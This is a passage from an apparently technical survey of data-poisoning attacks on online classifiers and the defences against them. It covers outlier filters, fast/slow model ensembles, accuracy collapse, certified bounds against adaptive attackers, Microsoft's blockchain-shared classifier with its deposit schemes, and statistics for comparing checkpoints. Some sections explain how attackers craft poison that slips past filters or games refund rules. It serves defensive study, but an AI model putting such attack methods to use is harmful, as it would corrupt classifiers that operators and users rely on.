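The theorem rules out one particular bad classifier, but the attacker may still be able to reach others. In the same example, the Slab filter limits the second feature only through the general limit on length, so the attacker can make the second weight large even though it can't reverse the first.

Both filters also depend on how well separated the classes are. An operator has to set $\tau$ large enough to accept most honest examples. That value is smaller than the distance from each class average to the boundary when the classes are far apart and tightly grouped, but not when they overlap. The distance-to-centroid filter runs into this problem sooner, because small variations in many features add up. If each of 784 features varies independently by about 0.3, a typical honest example is 8.4 from its class average, but only about 0.3 along any one direction.

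All of this assumes the attacker had no part in setting up the filter. Wang and colleagues computed the averages from a separate clean set of 100 to 5,000 examples, depending on the data, and kept them fixed. If an operator updated the averages from the live stream, an attacker could shift them first, as in Kloft and Laskov's detector. Fixed averages avoid that but become outdated as honest data drifts.

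### Easy and hard learning problems

In a running service, clean examples keep arriving and undo some of the damage from poisoning. Wang and colleagues show how much this matters with two artificial problems. In both, the learner starts with zero weights and a learning rate of 1, accepts inputs of length at most 1, and receives one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

The first problem has a single feature, equal to 1 or −1, and the label is its sign. One poisoned example can push a positive weight below zero, but never below −0.5, and the next clean example raises it by at least 0.5. Each poisoned example therefore causes at most one error, and the attacker can't make the learner misclassify more than 10% of the clean examples.

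The second problem has 10,000 features, and each clean example contains only one of them. Learning is slow because a clean example corrects only one weight, by at most 0.52. A poisoned example can change 1,000 weights and lower their total by at least 15.8, three times what the ten clean examples before it can restore. With probability above 99%, the attacker can make the learner misclassify at least half of the first million clean examples. Spam filters resemble this problem more than the first, since they have many features and most messages contain few of them.

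#### Experiments with the filters

Wang and colleagues tested the length limit and the two outlier filters on real data. They left out the trusted labeller because they had no suitable labelling rule. In the semi-online test, the attacker aimed for the exact reverse of the model trained on clean data.

| Data | Features | Clean examples | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | 9 | 400 | 80 |
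| IMDB film reviews | 100 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 784 | 8,000 | 100 |
| Bags and sandals | 784 | 8,000 | 100 |

With a loose filter, this usually brought the weights close to the target, even though the poison made up only 1 to 2% of the larger streams. The length limit was the weakest defence and the Slab filter was the strongest. The Slab filter could keep the weights from reaching the target while still accepting 70 to 80% of clean examples, and in that range the final model's error rate on clean test data stayed low. The theory didn't predict the exact threshold at which attacks began to work. A tight filter can make $C$ so large that an attack which is fast in theory runs out of examples. When the researchers raised the learning rate to 1, attacks succeeded in more of the range where the theory predicts they are easy.

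In the fully online test, 10% of each stream was poison, at random positions. The Slab filter again did best on all four data sets. The distance-to-centroid filter beat the length limit on all but the film reviews. Errors were lowest on the breast cancer records, which have few features, and highest on the film reviews. On the film reviews, attacks against the weaker filters caused more errors than there were poisoned examples. The best threshold usually accepted 70% or 90% of the examples. A tighter one discarded so much honest data that the model learned poorly.

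*Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning* (Seetharaman, Malaviya and colleagues, 2021) later reported less favourable results for Slab on six data sets, including three used before. When the attacker designed the poison to fit inside the filter's accepted region, nearly all of it got through. The table gives the resulting accuracy, in percent, with 10% poison and three constant learning rates.

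| Data | Clean examples accepted | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 43% | 87.4 | 87.4 | 87.9 |
| Banknote | 77% | 83.9 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 61% | 97.7 | 92.4 | 83.4 |
| Spambase | 70% | 89.3 | 68.9 | 63.7 |
| Breast cancer | 98% | 92.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Bags and sandals | 91% | 98.6 | 98.5 | 98.8 |

On half of the data sets, the learning rate made little difference. On the others, a higher learning rate made the classifier much easier to damage, and Spambase suffered the most. At a learning rate of 0.05, accuracy on Spambase fell from 80% with 5% poison to 65% with 15%. The Slab filter limits what poison can look like, but on data like this the poison it allows still does a lot of harm.

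Seetharaman and colleagues added a second step that estimates how strongly each accepted example would change the weights, and alters the example if its influence is above the recent average. At the highest rate in the table, this step raised accuracy on the breast cancer records from 52% to 68% against a different attack. But against the attack in the table, it lowered accuracy on the banknote data from 76% to 58%. A legitimate example can also be influential, and altering it discards useful information.

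### Combining a fast learner with a slow one

The learning rate presents operators with a dilemma, since a slow learner resists poison but can't keep up with drift. In 2019 Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, proposed running both kinds at once. Two logistic regression models learn from the same stream, one with a rate of 0.1 and the other with a rate of 0.0001. The system's output is a weighted average of their outputs,

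$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{fast}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{slow}},$$

and the system continually adjusts $\lambda$ to reduce the loss on a separate set of clean examples.

They tested this on handwritten digits, with 200 clean examples for the adjustment and $\lambda$ kept between 0.08 and 0.92. Before the attack, $\lambda$ was 0.92, so the fast model dominated. When poison made up 17% of the stream, the fast model got worse and $\lambda$ gradually fell to 0.08, so the slow model took over. After the attack ended and the fast model recovered, $\lambda$ returned to 0.92. Combining the models delayed the harm and sped up the recovery.

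The slow model works like a checkpoint that is always loaded, so nobody has to notice the attack or decide when to roll back. But it also learns from the poison, though a thousand times more slowly, so a long enough attack will spoil both models, whereas a saved checkpoint doesn't deteriorate. The switch also depends entirely on the 200 clean examples. If the attack affects only inputs unlike any of them, it won't change $\lambda$.

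Collinge and colleagues also tested a rejection rule, under which the learner ignores an example if the current model gives its label a probability below 10%. Unlike RONI, which had to train trial filters for each message, this rule needs only the prediction that the model makes anyway. They simulated an attack with 10% poison that aimed to make a classifier confuse the digits 6 and 9. The attack raised the error rate between those digits from 12% to 25% without the rule, but had no effect when the rule was used. The rule also didn't reduce accuracy when there was no attack.

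The rule removes the examples that would move a logistic regression model furthest, since the size of each step grows with the gap between the predicted probability and the label. An attacker can respond with inputs that the model classifies less confidently, which Collinge and colleagues expected to require a subtler and longer attack. Because the rule relies on the current model's predictions, it may, like RONI, reject honest examples of something new, and after a successful attack it may reject the corrections. An operator should therefore suspend the rule when retraining a damaged model on vetted data.

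### Accuracy that collapses all at once

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) found in *Attacks on Online Learners* that accuracy need not decline gradually as an attack grows stronger, so an operator may not get the warning that a gradual decline would give. They used a "teacher-student" model, which is standard in the physics of learning. A function called the teacher supplies the true labels, and the learner, called the student, tries to match it. An attacker intercepts the labels and shifts them part of the way towards those of a target function. The attacker incurs a penalty $C$ for altering labels, so $1/C$ measures the strength of the attack.

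For a linear learner that receives data in very large batches, they solved the problem exactly. Let $d$ be the learner's final distance from the truth, on a scale where 0 is the true function and 1 is the attacker's target. Then

$$d = \frac{1}{C+1}.$$

This changes smoothly with the strength of the attack. Now suppose the attacker wants every label reversed. The target has weights $-w$ where the truth has $w$, so the learner ends up with weights

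$$(1 - 2d)\,w = \frac{C-1}{C+1}\,w.$$

A linear classifier's answer depends only on the sign of its score, so accuracy is 100% whenever $C$ is above 1 and 0% whenever it is below. At an attack strength of 0.9, the weights have shrunk to 5% of their correct length but still point in the right direction, so the classifier makes no errors. At 1.1, the weights point in the opposite direction and the classifier misclassifies every input.

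In this model, an operator who monitored only accuracy would have had no warning of the decline. Monitoring the size of the scores, or a loss that depends on their size, would have revealed it much earlier.

Smaller batches soften the collapse but help the attacker. Margiotta and colleagues studied a "greedy" attacker who looks only one step ahead, and found an average final distance of

$$\frac{1}{\frac{P}{P+2}\,C + 1}$$

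for batches of $P$ examples. With $C = 1$ this is 0.50 for very large batches, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.75 for single examples. Their attacker applies the same shift to every label in a batch, and can tailor it more exactly when the batch is small. An attacker who can adjust each label separately does equally well at any batch size, so simply collecting examples into larger batches is no defence against that.

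Clean data weakens the attack considerably. If batches are large and the attacker can change only a fraction $\rho$ of the labels, the distance becomes about $1/(C/\rho + 1)$. When the attacker can change one label in ten, the attack has to be ten times as strong to cause the collapse. This assumes that the attacker doesn't know how much clean data the learner receives and so doesn't compensate for it.

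They also compared the greedy attacker, who knows the current model, with a clairvoyant one who knows the whole future stream. Against these simple learners, the greedy attacker did almost as well, even with single examples. Wang and Chaudhuri's all-knowing attacker may therefore exaggerate the danger less than it seems to.

In tests on real images, accuracy also fell steeply past a critical attack strength. This happened for logistic regression and a small neural network on handwritten digits, and for two larger networks with only their last layer retrained to tell cats from dogs. But the theory allows labels to take any value between true and false, whereas a person reporting spam can only say yes or no. The attackers also faced no filter or other defence.

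### Guarantees against an attacker who watches and adapts

A defence that withstands a few known attacks may fail against a new one. A certificate is a proven upper limit on the harm that any attack of a given kind can do. Earlier certificates covered attackers who corrupt a data set once, before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gave the first general method for producing certificates against attackers who observe the learner and respond at every step.

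Their attacker knows the learning rule and the whole history of the weights. Each example is poisoned with probability $\epsilon$ and honest otherwise, so $\epsilon$ is the attacker's share of the stream, not a distance. The poisoned example can be anything in an allowed set, such as all inputs up to a certain length.

They treat this as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state is the current weight vector $\theta$, and the action is the poisoned example $z$. The learner's update rule and the chance of an honest example determine the next state $\theta'$. The attacker's reward at each step is the loss $\ell(\theta)$, and the attacker tries to maximize its average over an unlimited run.

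Computing the best strategy exactly is usually out of the question, but one can bound its reward without finding it. Choose any bounded function $h$ of the weights, and compute

$$B = \sup_{\theta,\, z}\Big(\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[h(\theta')\big] - h(\theta)\Big),$$

the largest value over all possible weights and all allowed poisoned examples. The attacker's long-run average loss can't exceed $B$. Bose and colleagues prove this by duality in linear programming, but there is also a direct argument. At every step the expected loss is at most $B + h(\theta) - \mathbb{E}[h(\theta')]$. Add this up over $T$ steps and the $h$ terms cancel, except for the first and the last. Divide by $T$, and what remains of them vanishes as $T$ grows.

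The choice of $h$ determines how useful the bound is. Take a running average with a fixed step, $\theta' = (1-\eta)\theta + \eta z$, where honest points average zero and poisoned points can be at most a distance $r$ away. Let the loss be the displacement $\theta$ itself, in the attacker's preferred direction, and choose $h(\theta) = \theta/\eta$. Then

$$\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[h(\theta')] - h(\theta) = \theta + (\epsilon z - \theta) = \epsilon z \le \epsilon r.$$

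An attacker who controls 5% of the stream can move the average by at most 5% of $r$ in the long run, even if they choose each point in response to the learner. Kloft and Laskov's limit for the same share was 5.3%, because their accepted region moved with the average.

#### What the certificates cover

Bose and colleagues worked out certificates for two kinds of learner, in both cases with a quadratic function for $h$ and a computer search for the best one. The first estimates the average of normally distributed data. The second is a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. With inputs of length at most 1, its update is

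$$\theta' = (1 - \sigma\eta)\,\theta + \eta z \ \text{ if } \theta^\top z \le 1, \qquad \theta' = (1-\sigma\eta)\,\theta \ \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $z$ is again the input times its label. This is close to the perceptron with margin, except that the weights also shrink by a factor of $1 - \sigma\eta$ at every step. The shrinking means their length can never exceed $1/\sigma$ if it starts below that, and so limits how far any attacker can push them.

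The certificates don't cover logistic regression, naive Bayes, neural networks or the plain perceptron, which has no such limit. The researchers describe how to extend the method to classifiers with more than two classes.

An operator can also adjust the defence by changing the regularisation strength $\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ restrains the attacker but also stops the classifier from fitting honest data closely. Bose and colleagues choose $\sigma$ and the learning rate by minimising the loss on clean data plus a multiple of the certificate. They tune both on related tasks, because an operator rarely knows the data in advance. For example, they use pairs such as 4 and 9 to prepare a classifier for the digits 1 and 7.

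When the learner estimates an average, the adjustable defence is to add random noise to each update. In simulations with 20 features, Bose and colleagues found that suitably shaped noise greatly reduced the error under attack. Such noise seems unlikely to work against the strongest attacker in their model. Because the update is linear, the noise adds to the displacement the attacker causes. An attacker who sees the whole history can calculate the noise, subtract it, and choose the same points as before, and the noise then raises the average squared error. The benefit may have depended on the particular attacker simulated.

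#### The gap between the limit and real attacks

The researchers tested the classifiers on three sets of images and on HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings of language models' answers. For each image, they took the outputs of a pretrained neural network and reduced these to 30 features. The attacker controlled between 1% and 5% of the stream. For the image sets, they simulated three attacks, two using the gradient of the loss and one flipping labels, and recorded the worst result.

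The measured loss was always below the certificate. The true worst case lies between the two, because a better attack might do more harm and a better choice of $h$ might lower the certificate. On HelpSteer, poorly chosen settings raised both the certificate and the damage from the attacks, so the certificate was at least useful for identifying dangerous settings.

These classifiers had only a limit on input length, the defence that Wang and colleagues found weakest. The results are compatible because Wang and colleagues let their attacker place an unbroken run of poison at the end of the stream, whereas in the certified setting between 95% and 99% of examples are clean and randomly mixed with the poisoned ones, so they keep pulling the weights back. If an attacker could flood the filter for an hour, the certificate would not apply to that hour.

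The certificate also bounds hinge loss, which limits the error rate only indirectly. Every error has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a certificate of 0.2 guarantees an average error rate of at most 20%, but a certificate above 1 guarantees nothing about accuracy. The bound applies to the average over a long run, so the model could still do much worse on a particular day. The calculation has to be repeated when the honest data drifts, because it uses a sample of that data.

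A low limit on average loss over all mail does little against an attack on a single message, because such an attack can leave overall accuracy intact. An operator can in principle compute the limit for a chosen group of inputs instead, such as invoices, but the image tests used the same kinds of input that the classifier normally receives.

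## Public shared classifiers and the proposal to fork a corrupted model (2019 to 2020)

All the defences so far need an operator who can filter the training examples or restore an old version. Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, proposed a classifier that anyone could use and train, with no such operator. Contributors would pay a deposit and lose it if their data seemed to be wrong. If somebody corrupted the model anyway, each user could go back to an earlier version.

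### A classifier stored on a blockchain

A blockchain is a public record of transactions, grouped into blocks, that many computers store and extend together. On Ethereum, the blockchain that Harris and Waggoner used, people can also store programs called smart contracts. The computers run the same program on the same transactions, so they all get the same result.

Harris and Waggoner developed their design at Microsoft Research, which later renamed the project Sharing Updatable Models (SUM) on Blockchain. They put a classifier's weights and update rule into a smart contract. Anyone can read the weights and classify inputs on their own computer for free. To train the classifier, a contributor sends a labelled example and pays a transaction fee. The contract checks that the contributor has paid any required deposit, records the example and updates the weights.

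The fees are lower for small models. In May 2019, it cost about $4 to store a perceptron with 100 weights. Adding a film review containing 15 of the model's words cost 26 cents if the review changed the weights and 19 cents if it didn't. Just uploading MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits, would have cost about $65,000.

A public model can also outlive the company that made it. Harris gives the example of a fitness tracker from a start-up that may go bankrupt and shut down its servers. If the tracker's classifier is on a blockchain, it will keep working.

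But a public model also gives every attacker the inside knowledge that Zhang and colleagues assumed, including the current weights.

### Deposits and refunds

Harris and Waggoner wanted contributors to check each other's data without a central authority. They called their scheme Self-Assessment. It starts with a model that already works fairly well, and then has three steps:

1. Deposit: a contributor submits an example $(x, y)$ with a deposit $d$, and the model learns from the example immediately.
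2. Refund: after a waiting time $t$, the contributor can reclaim the deposit if the model's current answer for $x$ is $y$. The contract then counts the example as verified.
3. Take: if the model's current answer is something else, other contributors can claim part of the deposit, provided they have verified examples of their own.

Let $n(c)$ be the number of verified examples from contributor $c$. In Harris's version, a contributor $r$ who reports a bad example receives

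$$d \times \frac{n(r)}{\sum_c n(c)}.$$

If the deposit is 100 and the reporter submitted 90 of the 100 verified examples, the reporter gets 90. After a longer wait, anyone can claim what is left. Sharing the money this way makes it harder for an attacker to recover a deposit through a second account, because a new account has no verified examples.

The waiting time gives other people a chance to submit the same input with the correct label. Harris and Waggoner suggest at least a week. They also make the deposit inversely proportional to the time since the last update, so rapid changes are expensive. If an update made an hour after the last one requires a deposit of 1 unit, an update made after a minute requires 60.

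### Paying for improvement on a hidden test set

The second scheme needs a sponsor, such as a university or a company, that offers a bounty and supplies a test set. The sponsor divides the test set into 100 parts and publishes a hash of each one. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible, so the sponsor can't change the test set later. The contract picks ten parts at random for the sponsor to reveal immediately, and the rest stay hidden until training ends.

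Each contributor stakes one unit of currency and provides data. Let $h_0$ be the initial model, $h_t$ the model after contributor $t$'s data, and $L(h)$ a model's loss on the hidden test data, limited to the range from 0 to 1. With a bounty of one unit, contributor $t$ gets back the stake plus

$$L(h_{t-1}) - L(h_t).$$

Contributors therefore make money by reducing the loss and lose money by increasing it. After $T$ contributors, the payments sum to $L(h_0) - L(h_T)$ because the intermediate losses cancel, so the sponsor never pays more than the bounty.

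For a bounty of $B$ units, the contract repeats the calculation $B$ times. After each round, it drops anyone whose balance has fallen below one unit and compares the next contributor's model with the model from the closest earlier contributor who remains. Suppose the bounty is 100 and the initial loss is 0.30. The first contributor improves the model, the second poisons it, and the third repairs and improves it a little further.

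| Contributor | Loss afterwards | First round | Each later round | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.28 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +2.00 |
| Second (poisoner) | 0.31 | −0.03 | dropped | −0.03 |
| Third | 0.27 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +1.03 |

The poisoner loses only 0.03 units, because the contract drops them after one round, and a larger bounty wouldn't increase the penalty. Contributors also earn little for repairs. If the third contributor had only brought the loss back to 0.28, they would have earned 0.03 units in total, while the first contributor earned 2 for a smaller change. Harris and Waggoner suggest that contributors could stake more than one unit to cover larger losses, but they are unsure whether this would help.

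The sponsor could cheat too, by putting false labels in the test set and anonymously submitting data to match, so that honest contributors lose part of their stakes. Contributors can check for this because ten of the test set's 100 parts are revealed in advance. If 20 parts had false labels, there would be about a 10% chance that none of them was revealed. If only one did, the chance would be 90%, so the check works better against widespread fraud than against a small, targeted change. Any unspent bounty stays locked in the contract, so the sponsor can't save money by choosing a test set on which nobody can improve.

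At the end of training, the contract calculates the test loss of every version of the model. Harris and Waggoner use these losses for payments, but a user could also pick the best version from them, as in Littlestone's rule. The test set is public by then, so another round of training would need a new one.

Microsoft Research's *Leveraging blockchain to make machine learning models more accessible* describes a simulation of this scheme in which contributors added about 8,000 film reviews to a perceptron's training data. Contributors of good data made money, contributors of bad data lost their funds, and the perceptron's accuracy improved.

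### Harris's simulations

In 2020 Harris simulated the Self-Assessment scheme with a perceptron, naive Bayes and a nearest-centroid classifier. He used three data sets:

- news articles to classify as reliable or fake, using the 1,000 most common pairs of adjacent words
- fitness-tracker records to classify as cycling or running, using nine features based on heart rate, speed and gender
- 25,000 IMDB film reviews to classify as positive or negative, using the 1,000 most common words

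He trained each classifier on 10% of the training data before the simulation began. Two simulated contributors, one honest and one adversarial, then submitted the remaining examples, each once.

| | Honest contributor | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Highest deposit they would pay, on average | 50 | 100 |
| Average time between updates | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
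| Wrong labels | 0.01% | 100% |
| Chance of submitting | model's accuracy plus 15 percentage points | 100% |

The honest contributor and the adversary both had to wait one day before claiming a refund or reporting a bad example, and nine days before claiming what was left of a deposit. At their average submission rates, the adversary supplied about one example in seven, and a larger share when the honest contributor held back because accuracy was low or the deposit was too high.

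Harris measured accuracy on a fixed test set and compared it with a baseline, the accuracy each classifier reached when trained on all the data. On the fitness data, the baselines were 97.0% for naive Bayes and 95.1% for each of the other classifiers. Naive Bayes and nearest centroid stayed close to their baselines. The perceptron's accuracy dropped sharply several times, then recovered.

All three classifiers stayed accurate on the film reviews, where naive Bayes did best. On fake news, the perceptron was the most accurate, and naive Bayes exceeded its baseline despite the false labels. The honest contributor made a profit in every simulation, and the adversary lost money.

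### Why the perceptron's accuracy dropped

Harris suggested that the perceptron was more sensitive because it doesn't update on examples it already classifies correctly and so may get less reinforcement from correct data. This agrees with the theory, in which earlier clean examples protect counts and averages but not a perceptron.

The effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the labels are false, and the perceptron has accuracy $a$ on the inputs from both contributors. It updates on a false label when it would have classified the input correctly, and on a true label when it would have made a mistake. The share of updates that come from false labels is therefore

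$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)(1-a)}.$$

When one label in seven is false and the model is 95% accurate, the adversary supplies a seventh of the examples but causes 76% of the updates. As accuracy falls, honest examples cause a larger share of the updates. Their share passes half once accuracy drops below 86%, and reaches 72% at 70% accuracy. This fits the pattern Harris saw, in which accuracy fell and then recovered.

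It may also help explain why the perceptron coped better with film reviews. *Sharing Updatable Models (SUM) on Blockchain Simulation* describes an earlier run in which the perceptron's accuracy on the reviews stayed around 79%. At that accuracy, false labels cause only 39% of the updates. This is only a rough explanation, because the formula counts updates without measuring how much each one helps or harms.

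The number of features probably matters as well. A fitness record has a value for nearly all nine features, so one false label can change almost every weight, whereas a mislabeled film review changes only the weights of the words it contains. Harris thought the large number of features had helped on the film reviews. In Wang and colleagues' tests, results were worst on film reviews, but their attacker could design the inputs, while Harris's could only change the labels of real reviews.

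The adversary may not have caused all of the drops. Even when Harris trained the perceptron on all the correct labels, it misclassified about 5% of the fitness test examples, so a linear classifier probably can't separate the two activities perfectly. A perceptron never converges on such data, as the course chapter *The Perceptron Learning Algorithm* explains, so its accuracy can drop even without an attack. Harris's baseline was a single number for each classifier rather than a record of its accuracy over time without an attack, so it can't show how many of the drops the adversary caused.

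### A weak adversary and a persistent honest contributor

Harris's adversary reversed the labels of examples from the data set without choosing which ones to mislabel, so the simulation was closer to Khardon and Wachman's random noise than to a planned attack.

Nearest centroid is especially good at resisting this kind of noise. Suppose the two classes are the same size, with averages $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, and someone flips a random fraction $q$ of the labels in each. The averages become approximately

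$$(1-q)\mu_+ + q\mu_- \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-q)\mu_- + q\mu_+.$$

The averages of the two classes move towards each other by equal distances, so the boundary halfway between them stays where it was. With one label in seven flipped, the gap between the averages shrinks by two sevenths, but the classifier gives the same answers. In naive Bayes, each word's rates in the two classes also move closer together, but the class with the higher rate stays the same. The good results for these two classifiers are therefore weak evidence of how they would handle examples designed to do damage.

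On a public blockchain, an attacker could read the perceptron's weights and cancel them by submitting a few data points. In slides about their design, Harris and Waggoner proposed giving all inputs a standard length so that extreme inputs could not move a class average too far. Harris's simulations did not include an attacker who adapted to the model.

The honest contributor was also unusually persistent, and would still make 65% of possible submissions if the model's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance. Yet Microsoft's *Sharing Updatable Models (SUM) on Blockchain*, the project's code repository, tells anyone planning to submit bad data that others will notice the model's poor performance and "stop contributing to it". Stopping would protect their deposits, but a perceptron can't recover without new correct examples.

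Harris shows accuracy over time only in plots, so it is hard to judge how large the perceptron's drops were. He also gave both contributors the same starting balance, and suggested that later work test an adversary with much more money.

### Going back to an earlier block

Harris proposed two ways to recover a corrupted model. Users could fork it from an earlier time when its accuracy on a hidden test set was higher, or retrain it on data that the system had identified as good while the model was deployed. He didn't test either method, and the perceptron in his simulations recovered through further training on the same stream.

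Old versions are easy to obtain because the blockchain records every update in order. Processing the transactions up to a chosen block reproduces the model exactly as it was at that point, including the counts or totals it needs to continue learning. An operator doesn't need to save checkpoints, and an attacker can't delete the old versions. The record also contains the training examples and the accounts that submitted them, which would be useful for replay after a fork.

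But nobody can roll the model back for everyone. The damaged version stays in the contract and keeps accepting examples. Harris and Waggoner expect each user to choose a block where the model works well for them, possibly by testing it on their own hidden data. Two users with different test sets could choose different versions. Someone who doesn't test the model will probably keep using the latest version, even if it is corrupted.

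An application that keeps using the model from an old block stops benefiting from new training. To resume shared training from that version, someone has to put it in a new contract and persuade honest contributors to move there. In September 2020, storing a perceptron with 1,000 features cost about $46, and storing one with nine features cost about $13. Finding new contributors is a much bigger obstacle than the money, and the attacker can join the new project too.

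Harris suggests that an organisation could publish ratings of the models based on its own test sets. Most users would not have to test the models themselves, but they would have to trust the organisation, and one reason for using a blockchain was to avoid that kind of dependence.

### When a corrupted model judges the data

Retraining on data that the system has identified as good is risky. In Self-Assessment, data counts as good if its label matched the model's answer when the contributor claimed a refund. If an attacker has changed that answer, a false label can count as good and a correct one as bad.

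Suppose a perceptron classifies film reviews, and its weight for "brilliant" is 2. An attacker submits three reviews that contain only this word, all labelled negative. The weight falls to 1, then 0, then −1. If nobody responds before the waiting time ends, the model will classify "brilliant" as negative, and the attacker will recover all three deposits and gain three verified examples. An honest contributor who submitted "brilliant" with a positive label then can't get a refund, and the attacker can claim part of that deposit.

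Two correctly labelled reviews, submitted in time, would have raised the weight to 1 and reversed the result, and the attacker would have lost the deposits. The scheme therefore punishes failed attacks but can reward successful ones. Higher deposits make an attack riskier, but a successful attacker gets them back.

Harris and Waggoner recognised part of this problem, warning that an attacker might claim a refund from a very sensitive model before anyone corrected the bad data. They recommended a deposit high enough to discourage bursts of malicious data. The perceptron is the most sensitive of the three classifiers, and Harris found it the cheapest to use overall.

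He also reports that in his simulations, an adversary that corrupted the model could successfully report some of the honest contributor's correct examples as bad. The adversary couldn't take most of the money immediately, because it had fewer verified examples. For example, if an honest contributor has 900 verified examples and the adversary has 100, the adversary can take 5 units from an honest deposit of 50. The other 45 go to whichever of them claims the money first after nine days.

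An attacker could overcome that disadvantage by first submitting easy examples with correct labels. These earn refunds and count as verified, but they don't change a perceptron that already classifies them correctly. At 2019 and 2020 prices, submitting an example and claiming its refund would cost about 20 cents each, so 900 examples would cost roughly $360. Harris's adversary mislabelled everything, so it never tried this. Harris and Waggoner foresaw that people might submit only data that matched the model's answers, but they worried that this would bias the model towards what it already "knows". They suggested rejecting data that was too similar to earlier submissions.

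A user could restore an old perceptron and use it to recheck all the later examples, keeping only those whose labels match its predictions. This removes the circular influence of the corrupted model, but retraining on the remaining examples has no effect because the restored perceptron already classifies them all as labelled. To learn anything new, it needs examples whose labels contradict its predictions, and someone has to check those labels another way.

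The sponsor's test set provides an outside check, because the attacker doesn't control its labels. But Microsoft Research promoted Self-Assessment as a scheme that "requires no oversight", and without an outside check, a corrupted model can approve bad data.

### Cleaning the data later

One of Harris and Waggoner's two answers to corruption was for users to keep hidden test sets, which can show that a model has got worse even while the contract is giving refunds for false labels. A test set can help a user choose an old version of the model, but it doesn't identify which later examples are false.

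Harris and Waggoner also proposed cleaning the collected data afterwards and training a new model on it. People could use the new model privately or put it in a new contract to collect more data. For the cleaning, they suggested clustering, which groups similar inputs without using their labels. If 95 of the 100 reviews in a group have positive labels, the five negative ones are worth checking.

This might work well against the scattered errors in Harris's simulations. It would be less reliable against an attacker who submitted 100 similar reviews on an unusual subject, all with the same false label, because those reviews could form a group with no disagreement. Someone would have to check at least some of the labels by hand. Harris and Waggoner left the recovery of corrupted models to future work.

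The project remained a prototype. *Sharing Updatable Models (SUM) on Blockchain Demo* warns that the software is not ready for production. Most changes to the demo's code date from 2019 to 2022, and the 2024 changes mainly updated other software it depends on. Microsoft still had the code online in April 2026.

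## What a held-out accuracy check can and cannot detect (2021 to 2026)

Harris and Waggoner left each user to pick an old version of a model by testing it on hidden examples. An operator who rolls back a spam filter chooses a checkpoint in much the same way, so the choice depends on the quality of the test. A held-out set estimates accuracy from a sample, so chance can hide a small change. The set also goes out of date, and an attacker who knows what is in it can design an attack that it doesn't detect.

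### Sampling error

Suppose a filter correctly classifies a fraction $p = 0.85$ of a held-out set of $n = 1{,}000$ examples. If they are a random sample of the filter's traffic, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

or 2.2 percentage points either way.

If an attacker makes the filter misclassify every message in a group that forms 0.5% of traffic, such as one company's invoices, average accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point. The confidence interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$, so narrowing it to half a point either way takes about 19,600 examples. Even with that many, an operator who knew the earlier accuracy exactly would find a half-point fall statistically significant only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 40,000 examples.

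### Comparing two checkpoints on the same examples

If two checkpoints score 85% and 83% on separate sets of 1,000 examples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2 ± 3.2 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Testing both on the same examples removes most of that chance variation, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The comparison then depends only on the examples that one checkpoint classifies correctly and the other does not.

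Let $b$ be the number of examples that only the first checkpoint gets right, and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its 95% interval is about

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

Suppose the checkpoints disagree on 30 of the 1,000 examples, and the first is right on 25 of them. The difference is still 2 points, but the interval now runs from 0.9 to 3.1. If the checkpoints were equally good, a split this uneven would happen about once in 3,000 tries (McNemar's test).

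If two checkpoints of a two-class classifier disagree on a message, exactly one of them is right, so the operator has to label only the disagreements to compare their accuracy. Suppose the operator runs Monday's checkpoint and today's on 20,000 unlabelled messages. The attacked group contributes 100 disagreements, and Monday's checkpoint is right on all of them. Ordinary learning contributes another 200, and each checkpoint is right on half of those. After labelling those 300 messages, the operator knows that Monday's checkpoint is better by 0.33 to 0.67 percentage points of accuracy.

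Pairing can't make up for too few examples, though. A test set of 1,000 messages contains only about five from the attacked group. If Monday's checkpoint gets all five right, today's gets all five wrong, and they agree on everything else, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in 16.

### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score favours those that scored well by chance. If 100 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 85% and made unrelated errors, the highest score on 1,000 examples would be about 87.8%. Successive checkpoints of one filter share most of their errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller.

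There is a worst-case limit that holds however the errors are related. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $k$ measured accuracies are within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true ones. For 100 checkpoints, 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 6.4 points. For a single checkpoint it is 4.3, wider than the 2.2 above because the formula makes no use of the measured accuracy. Adding more checkpoints costs little, and even 10,000 of them raise the limit only to 8.0.

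If every score can be off by 6.4 points, the checkpoint with the best score could be almost 13 points less accurate than the best one available. The operator should therefore retest the chosen checkpoint on examples that weren't used to choose it. With another 1,000 examples, the interval is again about two points either way.

### Using one test set repeatedly

The formula also assumes that nobody used the test set to produce the checkpoints. An operator who looks at the scores, adjusts the filter and tests it again breaks that assumption. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how such reuse can make a filter overfit the test set, and how to limit the overfitting.

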